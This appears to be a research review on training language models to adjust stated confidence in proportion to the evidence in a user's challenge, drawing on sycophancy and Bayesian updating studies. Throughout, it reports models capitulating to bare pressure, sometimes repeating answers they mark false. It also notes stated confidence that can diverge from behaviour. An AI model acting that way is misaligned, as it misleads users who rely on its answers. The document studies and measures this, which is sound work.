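# Training Language Models to Adjust Their Confidence in Proportion to a Counterargument

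## Why a changed probability says more than a changed answer

When a user disputes a large language model's answer, the model can keep the answer or drop it. It can also change its stated confidence, the probability it gives, in words or numbers, that a fixed claim is true. Researchers who work on proportional updating want to reward a model for changing its confidence a lot when the user brings strong evidence and not changing it when the user brings none. Their work draws on recent studies of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with whatever a user seems to believe, and on a much older statistical literature about how far evidence should move a probability.

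Most studies of sycophancy count flips, that is, changed answers. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports that in an experiment by Philippe Laban and colleagues, the bare question "are you sure?" flipped 46% of classifications on average across ten models and seven tasks. But a flip is not always a fault. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compares two exchanges. In one, a model correctly calls Brendan Canty a musician, then switches to "poet" when the user expresses doubt. In the other, a model credits a violin concerto to Tchaikovsky, then reads a reference note and switches to the right composer, Max Bruch. Counting flips would not distinguish the two. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, disputed eleven leading models' answers to arithmetic questions and found both behaviours: one model worked the problem again and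 corrected itself, while another gave up correct answers without showing any work.

Marking each changed answer as good or bad would solve part of this problem, but it would not help when evidence should lower the model's confidence without changing its answer.

### Three challenges to one answer

Suppose a user asks a model which of two towns has more people. The model names one of them and gives its answer a probability of 0.80. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so here they are 4 to 1. The user then challenges the answer, meaning that the user sends a message disputing it, with or without evidence. Consider three such messages, each sent on its own to a model that stands at 0.80:

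- "Are you sure?" This is bare pressure, a challenge that carries no evidence.
- A report that an almanac names the other town. The almanac is right on 75% of two-option questions.
- A census document whose contents would be twenty times as probable if the other town were the larger.

Bayes' rule gives the target posterior, the probability that the model should state after seeing the evidence. The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If the model's answer is right, the almanac names the other town only when it errs, 25% of the time. If the answer is wrong, the almanac names the other town 75% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 1/3, or 3 to 1 against the answer, so the odds fall from 4 to 1.33, which is a probability of 1.33/2.33 = 0.57.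 The census document lowers the odds from 4 to 0.2, a probability of 0.17. Bare pressure is equally probable after right and wrong answers, which a tester can ensure by sending it after every answer, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the model should stay at 0.80.

| Challenge | Evidence against the answer | Odds afterwards | Target posterior | Fall in log-odds | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
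| Bare pressure | 1 to 1 | 4 | 0.80 | 0 | stands |
| Almanac | 3 to 1 | 1.33 | 0.57 | 1.1 | stands |
| Census document | 20 to 1 | 0.2 | 0.17 | 3.0 | changes |

Suppose a developer trains the model with a reward of 1 when it ends on the option the evidence favours and 0 otherwise. The original answer is still more likely to be right after either bare pressure or the almanac, so the model gets the same reward for keeping it, whatever its confidence. Yet the almanac should lower the model's confidence by 23 points, and bare pressure should not lower it at all. A model that drops from 0.80 to 0.51 on reading "are you sure?" also gets the full reward because it has kept its answer, although only evidence of nearly 4 to 1 against that answer would justify such a drop.

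People also give ground in this partial way. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an employee who has met the clients and is nearly certain that a deal will fail, but whose boss is convinced it will close. The employee tells the boss that it might not work out but that there is still hope. This reply moves towards the boss's view without endorsing it, so a test that records only endorsements misses the shift.

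### Log-odds and the weight of evidence

Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing these changes, because equally strong evidence moves some probabilities further than others. The almanac that takes a model from 0.80 to 0.57 would take it from 0.50 to 0.25, but from 0.99 only to 0.97. Log-odds, defined as ln(p/(1−p)) for a probability p, remove this distortion. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is called the weight of evidence, and Good gives the rule in *Weight of Evidence*: the initial log-odds plus the weight of evidence equal the final log-odds. A probability of 0.80 has log-odds of 1.39 and the almanac's weight of evidence is −1.10, so the final log-odds are 1.39 − 1.10 = 0.29, which is a probability of 0.57.

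The idea comes from wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park, where I. J. Good worked with Alan Turing. In *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*, Good credits Turing with the factor that multiplies the odds and with the ban, a unit for the factor's logarithm. Good judged a tenth of a ban, or deciban, to be about the smallest weight of evidence that a person can perceive. On that scale, the almanac weighs about 5 decibans and the census document 13.

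Weights can be added only if the pieces of evidence are independent of each other both when the claim is true and when it is false, as Good states. If the user produces both the almanac and the census document, and neither draws on the other, the falls of 1.1 and 3.0 sum to 4.1 and the model's probability should end at 0.06. If the almanac copied its figures from the same census, it adds almost nothing to the census document. Asking "are you sure?" has zero weight, so asking it five times should leave the probability unchanged.

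Good also shows why subtracting probabilities fails as a measure of support. A gain of 0.25 can raise a hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.75 or from 0.75 to certainty, but it would raise one at 0.90 to 1.15, which is impossible. Botas and colleagues chose log-odds for their measure of sycophancy for similar reasons. A move from 0.50 to 0.55 is only about 0.2 in log-odds, while a move from 0.95 to 0.99, a smaller change in probability, is about 1.65.

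Log-odds also separate two things that a flip rate combines, how sure the model was at first and how far the evidence moved it. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, studied 13 checkpoints, which are versions of open models saved at successive stages of training. For each multiple-choice question, they measured the lead of the model's own answer over a rival option, and the push, which is how much a suggestion in the prompt reduced that lead. The answer switches to the rival only if the push is at least as large as the lead. In the example of the two towns, the lead is 1.39 and the proper push from the almanac is 1.10, so the answer stays the same. If the model had started at a probability of 0.70, its lead would have been 0.85, and the same push would have changed the answer. Two models can therefore weigh evidence identically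 and still flip at different rates because one was surer at the start.

Yao and colleagues found that, within a checkpoint, the push from a plain "I think the answer is X" varied by at most a factor of three between loosely and firmly held answers, while the lead was several times larger for the firmly held ones. Training after the first, general stage multiplied the lead by about two to twenty, so later checkpoints flipped less often under such suggestions, even though the suggestions pushed them at least as hard. Huang and Zhang report a related pattern for moral judgements: a mildly worded opposing opinion had an effect about 40 percentage points larger on cases where a model was close to undecided than on cases where it always gave the same verdict.

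### Capitulation and stubbornness as errors of size

Once a challenge has a weight, yielding too much and yielding too little can be measured on one scale. The error is the fall in the model's log-odds minus the fall that the evidence warrants. It is positive when the model capitulates and negative when it is stubborn. A model that goes from 0.80 to 0.31 after reading the almanac has fallen by 2.2 when the evidence warranted 1.1, so it has treated a 3 to 1 source as a 9 to 1 source. A model that goes only to 0.75 has fallen by 0.3, which is stubborn. A model can also be stubborn even if it changes its answer. If it reads the census document and settles at 0.40, it has switched towns, but its log-odds have fallen by 1.8 when the document warranted a fall of 3.0.

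Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, define factual sycophancy in similar terms, as an update that gives the user's assertion more weight than its value as evidence justifies. They use Bayes' rule as a standard for judging updates, without assuming that models follow it. They judge an update by the support available at the time, so the model that moved to 0.57 made no mistake even if the almanac later proves wrong. They are cautious about the standard because in ordinary conversation nobody knows exactly how informative a source is, and most exchanges lie somewhere between a plainly false claim and a reliable correction. Real users won't supply likelihood ratios as exact as those for the two towns.

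The two errors can also offset each other. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) compared models' stated probabilities with those calculated by applying Bayes' rule to the models' own earlier estimates. When a model reacts too little to evidence, a user's opinion that agrees with the evidence can move its probability closer to the correct value. They class this as being right for the wrong reason, so a small average error is weak proof that a model handles either evidence or pressure well.

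### Scoring a stated probability

Bayes' rule determines how far a model should move from 0.80, but not whether 0.80 was the right starting probability. That depends on calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the claims turn out true. Of a hundred claims to which a calibrated model gives 0.80, about eighty are true. Many released models are poorly calibrated. On a broad test of school and professional knowledge, the released models that Yao and colleagues measured gave their own answers a median probability between 0.89 and 1.0, well above the share they got right. If a model starts at 0.97 when 0.80 would be right, updating correctly on the almanac still leaves it at 0.92 instead of 0.57.

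The Brier score and the log score are two standard ways to score a stated probability once the truth is known. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for true and 0 for false, so 0.80 on a true claim scores 0.04, and lower is better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so 0.80 on a true claim scores −0.22, and higher is better. Both are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually believes. Both scores also differ between a reply of 0.80 and a reply of 0.57, while a reward for flips does not.

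### How training could change the response

Developers have three main ways to put such a target into a model.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example replies so that it becomes more likely to produce them. For the almanac, an example reply would keep the original town and lower its probability to 0.57.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of replies to the same message, making the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives DPO's implicit reward as β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)), where π(y) is the probability of reply y under the model being trained, π_ref(y) is its probability under a fixed reference model, and β controls the strength of the update.

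Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several replies to one message, a reward function scores each, and training favours the replies that score above the group's average. If a flip-based reward gives the same score to replies that state probabilities of 0.80, 0.57 and 0.51, none of them scores above the average and the model learns nothing from comparing them.

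Preference training can teach a model to give in to users because raters often like agreement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict which reply people would prefer, and its predictions become the reward. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested public reward models on questions that included a user's mistake or doubt. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, replies that agreed with the user received higher rewards on average than replies that corrected the user. Training on such a reward amplifies the bias toward agreement.

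Studies disagree about how much of the habit comes from preference training. Blank and colleagues found that the open model OLMo-3-7B abandoned correct answers under challenge 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO, a form of preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested the same model with other questions and rebuttals, and got 60.5% after SFT and 63.8% after DPO. Across three model families and three tests, their SFT checkpoints were already at least 92% as sycophantic as the preference-trained ones. Preference data is probably one cause among several, so a developer who corrects only the preference training may leave much of the habit in place.

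Training a model not to give in can make it too resistant to change, because a reward for unchanged answers reinforces resisting pressure and ignoring evidence equally. The two already occur together in released models. Shapira and colleagues studied in-context updating and found that Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also adopted suggestions from a credible source only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, and half of all these suggestions were correct. Ma and colleagues found that training against pressure often also reduced warranted corrections. A model trained this way to stay at 0.80 after "are you sure?" may also stay there after seeing the almanac and the census document.

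## Measuring how far a model moves before training

Before training a model to adjust its confidence by the right amount, a developer needs to know how far that confidence already moves. This requires the model's probability for a claim before the challenge, its probability for the same claim afterward, and a target posterior to compare with the second. The first difficulty is that a developer can get several probabilities for the same answer from a language model, and these often differ.

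### Three ways to get a probability

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to show it its answer and ask for a percentage, or for a choice from a scale that runs from "no chance" to "almost certain". This works on any model, and it produces the number that users see and that a reward on stated confidence would use. However, the number is often a poor guide to which answers are right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities in four models on two multiple-choice tests. It used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Stated confidence scored between 0.51 and 0.68, and token probabilities between 0.62 and 0.80. On one of the tests, Gemma 4 31B answered "100" more than 98% of the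 time, so there was almost no variation to measure.

At each step, a model's output layer assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, testers read the probabilities of the option letters. These are often too extreme, so testers divide the underlying scores by a constant, the temperature, which they choose so that confidence matches accuracy on a separate set of questions. The method takes little compute and detects small changes, but many commercial models don't expose these probabilities. Free-form answers have no option letters, so testers use substitutes. One is the average likelihood of the tokens in the answer, which also depends on how the model phrases it. Another is P(True), for which the tester asks the model whether its answer is true or false and reads the probability of "true".

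Repeated sampling estimates a model's confidence in an answer by asking the same question perhaps 20 times and taking the share of replies that give that answer. It requires no self-report or access to the model's internals. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that repeated sampling was usually the best calibrated method on quiz questions when four open models were given a series of hints towards an answer. However, it takes more compute than a single reply and is coarse at the top of the scale. With 20 samples, the estimate moves in steps of 0.05, and if all 20 agree it is 1.0, whose log-odds are infinite.

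The choice of measurement method can reverse the result. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) put 200 trivia questions to the open model Qwen2.5-7B, sent a second message, and recorded the average change in several measures on the same conversations.

| Second message | Stated confidence | Answer likelihood | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.01 |
| Disputes it and supplies a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.26 |
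| Disputes it and supplies the right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | 0.00 |

Asking the model again lowered its stated confidence, raised its confidence as measured by likelihood, and barely changed its P(True). The pattern also differs between models. Phi-4's stated confidence rose after every one of these messages. A tester should therefore choose one method before starting and use it throughout. If a project will reward stated confidence, stated confidence has to be the main measure, with one of the others as a check.

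Some of the movement is unrelated to the message's content. Zhang, Yang and colleagues replaced real hints with filler, such as the question "Is this a valid hint?" and the answer "Yes". In a city-guessing game, this filler raised Qwen2.5-72B's P(True) by 15 percentage points. A real hint lowered the stated confidence of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B by 9 points. Tests of how models respond to challenges therefore also need a filler message, to measure how much a model drifts just because the conversation is longer.

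### Keeping the claim fixed

Suppose the model in the two-town example reads the census document and updates perfectly. Its probability for the first town falls from 0.80 to 0.17, so it switches to the other town and reports a confidence of 0.83. A tester who records only the model's confidence in its current answer will see a rise from 0.80 to 0.83 and conclude that strong evidence against the model's answer made it slightly more confident. With two options, the tester can correct this by subtracting the new confidence from 1. With more options or free-form answers, the remaining probability could be spread over any number of alternatives, so the tester has to ask about the original claim each time: "What is the probability that the first town has more people?"

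In the city game, Zhang, Yang and colleagues measured how steadily confidence rose as hints accumulated, on a scale where 1 is a rise at every step and 0 is no trend. With repeated sampling, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.03 when they measured confidence in the city the model currently named, and 0.63 when they measured confidence in the correct city throughout.

Tran measures P(True) for whichever answer the model currently gives, which limits what the results can show about updating. Still, on the questions where Qwen2.5-7B gave up a right answer for the user's wrong one, P(True) was on average 0.85 lower for the new answer than for the old. The model was repeating an answer that it marked as false when asked, so these flips look more like compliance than a change in the model's estimate. Confirming this would also require measuring P(True) for the original answer after the challenge.

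The first measurement can also bias the second. If the model has written "80%" in the conversation, it may stay near that number to be consistent. The tester can avoid this by asking for the first probability in a separate copy of the conversation.

### Advice of stated accuracy

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, built an experiment that meets these conditions. Their main subject was Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. In the first turn, the model chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. It got about three-quarters of these questions right. The researchers read its confidence from the probabilities of the letters "a" and "b", so the model never wrote down a number that it could later see. They adjusted these probabilities using a temperature they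 had fitted on 40,000 other questions.

The second prompt repeated the question and described another language model, trained on the same data, with a stated accuracy. The researchers invented this adviser, so they could make its advice agree with the model's first answer, oppose it, or reveal nothing. They varied the stated accuracy from 50% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. In half of the conditions the model could see its first answer in the transcript, and in the other half the researchers had replaced it with "xx". They tested each of 2,000 questions under all 36 conditions. They tracked confidence in the option that the model had chosen first, even when the model switched to the other one.

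The prompt states the adviser's accuracy, so the researchers can calculate the target posterior exactly, as with the almanac. They call a reasoner who always reaches it the ideal observer. A model that starts at 0.80 should fall to 0.63 when an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees.

Gemma 3 12B's confidence fell much further. With the first answer hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as the ideal observer's, while agreeing advice moved it 1.10 times as far. In the example, a fall 2.58 times the warranted size would take the model's confidence from 0.80 to 0.37, so it would switch to the other option. This ratio compares changes in probability, but in log-odds the same fall is about 2.3 times the warranted one, so ratios from studies that use different scales aren't directly comparable.

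Oversensitivity is clearest when the advice carries no information. On a two-option question, an adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than chance, so its opinion should carry no more weight than "are you sure?" When its first answer was hidden, Gemma 3 12B still switched answers more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above about 0.77. This threshold rose to 0.92 for advisers with 60% accuracy and 0.96 for those with 70%. An ideal observer switches only when its initial confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy, so its thresholds would be 0.60 and 0.70.

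### How one model can be both stubborn and oversensitive

The model changed its mind less often when it could see its first answer. Averaged over all kinds of advice, the rate was 32.5% with the answer hidden and 13.1% with it visible. After opposing advice, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. When the prompt gave no advice, the model never abandoned a visible answer, and its confidence in that answer rose although it had received no new information. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, after a similar tendency in people.

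The score for each condition is the average of the model's final confidence minus the ideal observer's. A positive score means the model is overconfident in its first answer, and a negative score means it is underconfident.

| Advice | First answer | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | hidden | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.15 |
| None | visible | +0.21 | +0.14 | +0.14 |
| Agreeing | hidden | +0.05 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
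| Agreeing | visible | +0.09 | +0.07 | +0.05 |
| Opposing | hidden | −0.30 | −0.34 | −0.31 |
| Opposing | visible | +0.09 | +0.01 | −0.25 |

If +0.01 were the only figure available for Gemma 3 27B, I would worry about it as a tester, because it suggests that the model handles opposing advice almost perfectly.

The same model's confidence ended 0.34 too low when its answer was hidden, and 0.14 too high when its answer was visible but it received no advice. These two errors happened to offset each other, but not in GPT-4o, which stayed far too responsive to opposing advice even when its answer was visible.

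A small calculation shows how both errors can live in one model. Suppose that seeing its own answer adds 1.1 to a model's log-odds, and that the model counts opposing evidence at twice its proper weight. Starting from 0.80, it reads "are you sure?" and rises to 0.92. This is an error on the stubborn side. The almanac warrants a fall of 1.1, and the model falls by 2.2 − 1.1 = 1.1, so it arrives at exactly the right place, 0.57. The census document warrants a fall of 3.0, and the model falls by 4.9, to 0.03 instead of 0.17. The same model is stubborn against weak challenges, capitulates to strong ones, and looks flawless in between. (Fitting a slope and an intercept to many challenges can separate the two errors.)

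Kumaran and colleagues found the same mixture when they subtracted the average boost from seeing the answer. The remaining response to opposing advice was 2.0 times the warranted size, not far below the 2.58 times found when the answer was hidden.

They also checked where the boost comes from. In an easy task, picking the even number from a pair, the model changed a wrong answer planted in its first turn 74.5% of the time but changed its real answer only 8.8% of the time, which suggests it was not simply copying its earlier reply. The bias was just as large for invented cities whose latitudes were all in the prompt, so it does not seem to come from text in the prompt outweighing knowledge stored in the model's weights. It disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to a different language model. The model then changed the answer 31.3% of the time when it was hidden and 33.2% when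 it was visible. The boost seems to depend on the model treating the answer as its own.

For a developer, this means running every challenge both with the first answer visible and with it hidden, and including a condition without advice in each case. The visible runs show how the model will behave with users, since a normal conversation contains its earlier replies. The hidden runs show how the model weighs the evidence when it can't see its first answer. A developer who tested Gemma 3 27B only with visible answers might decide it needed no training.

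The experiment covers a narrow case, since the advice came from another model with a stated accuracy, whereas users seldom say how reliable they are. It also measured confidence from token probabilities rather than the model's own statements. After opposing advice, the ratios were similar in the other models whose probabilities the researchers could read, at 3.40 for Gemma 3 27B and 2.44 for GPT-4o. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview also changed its mind less often when its answer was visible (18.1% of the time) than when it was not (42.6%). All of these models are now old. Claude Opus 5 may well err in the other direction, as it seldom followed even a credible source in the tests by Shapira and colleagues.

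Kumaran, Fleming, Markeeva and their co-authors published a later journal version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. They keep both conclusions and report that the two biases appear across diverse models, and in reasoning tasks as well as simple factual questions. The figures here are from the 2025 version.

### Calibration from turn to turn

Users can challenge an answer more than once. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, followed conversations for up to five turns and measured calibration at each turn. Their metric, ECE@T, is the expected calibration error (ECE) of the answers at turn T. ECE groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps.

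After each answer, the researchers sent a message chosen at random from eight kinds, such as "Are you certain about that?", an insult, or a suggestion of a different answer. They measured Llama 3.1 8B's confidence by the likelihood of its answer. Between the first and second turns, the error in its confidence rose from 6 to 26 percentage points on trivia, from 7 to 22 on science questions, and from 24 to 35 on a set of search queries. The model had become overconfident. In 24% of the conversations where its confidence rose, its answer had changed from right to wrong.

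These figures describe the model's current answer at each turn, so they don't measure how far its confidence in a fixed claim moved. Calibration error can grow while confidence stays the same, because accuracy drops when the model abandons correct answers. A model that gives in to every user can also be perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, if it reports 0.30 confidence each time and is right 30% of the time.

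The measured change also depends on how the tester asks for confidence. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that the error in Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence on trivia rose from 44 to 58 points after a challenge. Tran found that the error fell from 50 to 38 points for the same model on questions from the same collection. Stated confidence in Tran's test was about 30 points below accuracy at both turns, so the fall was not an improvement.

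To correct the confidence scores, Zhang, Li and colleagues built MTCal, a small network that reads the language model's hidden states, the internal activations from which the model produces its next token. The language model stays unchanged. They group the training answers at each turn by likelihood and train the network, with a squared-error loss, to predict the accuracy of an answer's group instead of a 1 or 0 for whether that answer was correct. At the second turn, MTCal's error was between 2 and 9 points for every combination of three models and three datasets. On Llama's trivia answers it was 2 points, compared with 26 for the raw likelihood and 21 for a variant that ignored which turn an answer came from.

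The gain is smaller on the Brier score, which also measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. On the same trivia conversations, the score improved from 0.222 to 0.200. MTCal therefore mostly corrects the overall confidence level at each turn. But it shows that a model's hidden states contain enough information for a reasonably calibrated estimate after a challenge, even when the model's stated confidence is far off.

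In one example, MTCal's confidence in the answer "Henry IV" rose from 0.65 to 0.69 to 0.75 as the model repeated it through two rounds of bare pressure. An outside observer can reasonably become more confident here, even though the messages contained no evidence. If models keep right answers more often than wrong ones, then a model that kept its answer is more likely to be right. The model itself still shouldn't raise its confidence merely because someone questioned it.

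ConfChat uses MTCal's estimates to choose the reply. At each step it takes the five most likely tokens and scores each one as 0.4 times its probability plus 0.6 times MTCal's confidence. From the second turn on, it also includes the candidates and scores from the first turn. Accuracy at the first turn rose by 1.3 points on average and then stayed fairly stable under pressure. But none of the follow-up messages offered real evidence, so these tests don't measure whether ConfChat would let a model accept a sound correction. Because ConfChat carries first-turn scores forward, it will favour the first answer whatever the user says.

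### Whether models act on their confidence

Rewarding a model's stated confidence is useful only if that number is connected to the model's behavior. Otherwise, a model could learn to write 0.57 after reading the almanac but still behave as it did at 0.80. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) looked for this connection in abstention, the choice not to answer.

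Researchers first recorded models' confidence on 1,000 four-option factual questions, then asked the same questions with abstaining as a fifth option. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, and its earlier confidence, read from token probabilities, predicted which ones far better than question difficulty did. When its confidence was about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

Such a prediction could still reflect a common cause, so the researchers intervened in Gemma 3 27B directly, using activation steering. They averaged the model's internal activations on questions where it was confident, subtracted the average for questions where it was not, and added the difference to its activations while it answered new questions. Steering towards low confidence made the model abstain on 66.5% of questions, and steering towards high confidence cut that to 7.0%. By their statistical breakdown,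 67% of the effect came from confidence moving between the abstain option and the real answers, and 26% from a change in how readily the model abstained at a given confidence.

The experiment is good evidence that an internal state related to confidence drives the decision, though its design makes the effect somewhat easier to produce. The researchers counted a question as confident when the best answer had a large lead over the abstain option, so their steering direction partly encodes "answer rather than abstain".

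The models were then told to abstain when their confidence was below a stated percentage. They abstained more at higher thresholds, but GPT-4o did not apply the thresholds literally. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only about 46%.

In all four models, stated confidence helped predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities, although it was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. In Kumaran's study of reported confidence, models answered a question and rated their confidence, and only later learned that they could either show the answer to a user or say "I don't know". Across eight pairings of model and test, the AUROC of ratings on a verbal scale was typically 0.13 higher for predicting this later decision than for predicting whether the answer was right. For token probabilities,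 the typical difference was 0.02. In Gemma 4, steering along a direction specific to stated confidence also changed how often the model abstained, which is causal evidence that the internal state behind the stated number affects abstention.

Because the stated number is connected to behaviour, a reward based on it may change more than the wording of a reply. But the number reflects the model's readiness to stand by an answer more than the answer's chance of being right, so the reward has to tie it to whether the answer is correct. Neither study trained models to state different numbers, and training could break the connection they found. A developer can check for this by offering the option to abstain after each challenge, both before and after training. If the trained model's stated confidence falls when it reads the almanac but it is still just as willing to answer, the training has changed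 only what it reports.

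## Deciding how much a challenge should move the probability

To calculate a target posterior, a developer needs the model's probability before the challenge and the weight of evidence in the challenge. The developer can measure the probability but must get the weight from another source, and the model will learn any error in that weight during training.

### Five sources of a target

The cleanest target comes from evidence with known likelihoods. The developer writes a program that draws a true answer and then generates evidence with fixed probabilities, so Bayes' rule gives the exact posterior. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) did this with invented protein classes, for which a program set the probability of each laboratory measurement.

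A developer who prefers real questions can invent only the source and state its accuracy, as Kumaran and colleagues did with their adviser. The developer can then calculate the likelihood ratio from that accuracy.

When a challenge comes with neither a program nor an accuracy, as is the case for ordinary challenges, the developer can ask a model how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false, then put the answers into Bayes' rule. BASIL derived its posteriors from models' own estimates in a similar way. Alternatively, the developer can show the model the same evidence in neutral wording, with no user disputing the claim, and use its answer as the target.

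Developers can also set no target and instead score the model's stated probability against the truth once it is known. Under a proper scoring rule, the model gets its best average score by moving its probability as far as the evidence warrants.

| Source of the target | Cost | Main error | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known process | Low once the program exists | None in the target itself | Invented or simulated questions |
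| Stated accuracy | Low | Wrong assumptions about how the source errs | Reports from sources, but not arguments |
| Elicited likelihoods | Two or more extra model calls per challenge | Weights too large, sometimes in the wrong direction | Any text |
| Answer without pressure | One extra call per challenge | Keeps the model's own mistakes in weighing evidence | Any evidence that has a neutral wording |
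| Outcome only | Many questions with known answers | Noise, and bias from which answers users challenge | Any claim that somebody can eventually check |

Training only on exact targets may not teach a model to judge a user's message that contains no numbers. Filbry and colleagues found that models generally broke Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning. But reasoning models computed the exact posterior when the prompt gave the likelihoods, and they stayed consistent over more than ten observations. When the likelihoods are given, the remaining task is mostly arithmetic that strong models can already do.

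### From a source's accuracy to a likelihood ratio

If a source is right with probability r on a two-option question, its answer has a likelihood ratio of r/(1−r) in favor of the option it names. For the almanac, this ratio is 3.

When a question has more wrong options, a source is less likely to name any particular one of them by accident. If there are k options and a source with accuracy r spreads its errors evenly, it names a given wrong option with probability (1−r)/(k−1). The likelihood ratio for the option it names over any other is then r(k−1)/(1−r). On a four-option question, a source with 75% accuracy has a ratio of 0.75/(0.25/3) = 9 for its option over the model's.

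The factor of 9 compares two options, so a developer who divides the model's odds by it will usually get the wrong target. Suppose the source names option B, while the model gives A a probability of 0.80 and splits the remaining 0.20 evenly among B, C and D.

| Option | Before | Chance that the source names B if this option is right | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.800 | 0.083 | 0.067 | 0.52 |
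| B | 0.067 | 0.750 | 0.050 | 0.39 |
| C | 0.067 | 0.083 | 0.006 | 0.04 |
| D | 0.067 | 0.083 | 0.006 | 0.04 |

The last column divides each product by their sum. The model's confidence in its answer should fall to 0.52. Dividing its odds of 4 by 9 would instead give a probability of 0.31, which is right only if the model had put all of the remaining 0.20 on B. If it had put 0.02 there, its confidence should fall only to 0.69. On questions with several options, the developer therefore has to record the model's probability for each one.

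The ratio of 9 also assumes that errors are spread evenly across the wrong answers. If B is a popular misconception, a source that errs may nearly always choose it. If all the errors fall on B, the ratio drops to 3.

An accuracy estimated from a short record deserves less trust than one from a long record. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, gave each source a visible record of c correct and w incorrect measurements on two-option questions. They treated every accuracy as equally likely before seeing the record, which makes the ratio for one new report (c+1)/(w+1). A source that was right three times out of four has a ratio of 2, compared with 2.9 for one that was right 75 times out of 100.

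The calculation also assumes that the source and the model make mistakes independently, but two language models trained on the same data may well make the same mistakes. Suppose an adviser is right 75% of the time overall, but only 25% of the time on the questions that the model gets wrong. If the model is right on 80% of questions, the adviser must be right on 87.5% of those. It then disagrees with 12.5% of the model's right answers and 25% of its wrong ones, so disagreement is twice as likely when the model is wrong, rather than three times as likely. The target after a disagreement is therefore 0.67 instead of 0.57.

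### Repetition and shared sources

If the user pastes the almanac's entry a second time, the second copy has a likelihood ratio of 1, because once the model has seen the entry, another copy is equally probable whichever town is larger. A model that multiplied by 3 for each of three copies would treat the evidence as 27 to 1 and lower its probability from 0.80 to 0.13 instead of 0.57.

The same holds when the copies look different. Huang and colleagues trace every report to its evidence roots, the separate observations on which it rests, and compute the target from the distinct roots. A report that relays an old observation leaves the target unchanged, whoever repeats it. Two small models trained on exact targets for single conversations did not fully learn this, and still moved by about 1.0 in log-odds after eight relays. This movement fell to about 0.1 when the training also compared matched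 conversations, requiring no change after a relay and the full change after a new observation.

Many real sources are only partly independent. Three reporters who interview the same witness can each mishear a different detail, so the second and third reports still add some evidence. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated how much such reports add in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*. In their simulated worlds, two sources each issue three reports on a yes-or-no question, and every report has a 65% chance of being right. They measured dependence as the correlation between the correctness of two reports from the same source. The table shows how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are worth, and how many Claude Haiku 5.5 counted them as.

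| Dependence | Correct value | Correct likelihood ratio | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3.00 | 6.4 | 3.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.9 | 2.64 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.2 | 2.18 |
| 1 (copies) | 1.00 | 1.9 | 2.91 |

Even moderate dependence removes most of the value of the extra reports. Haiku overcounted at every level of dependence and treated three copies as almost three separate reports. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol matched the correct values almost exactly at the two middle levels, but the prompt had stated the dependence and every other parameter. GPT-6 Luna moved too little from the starting probability.

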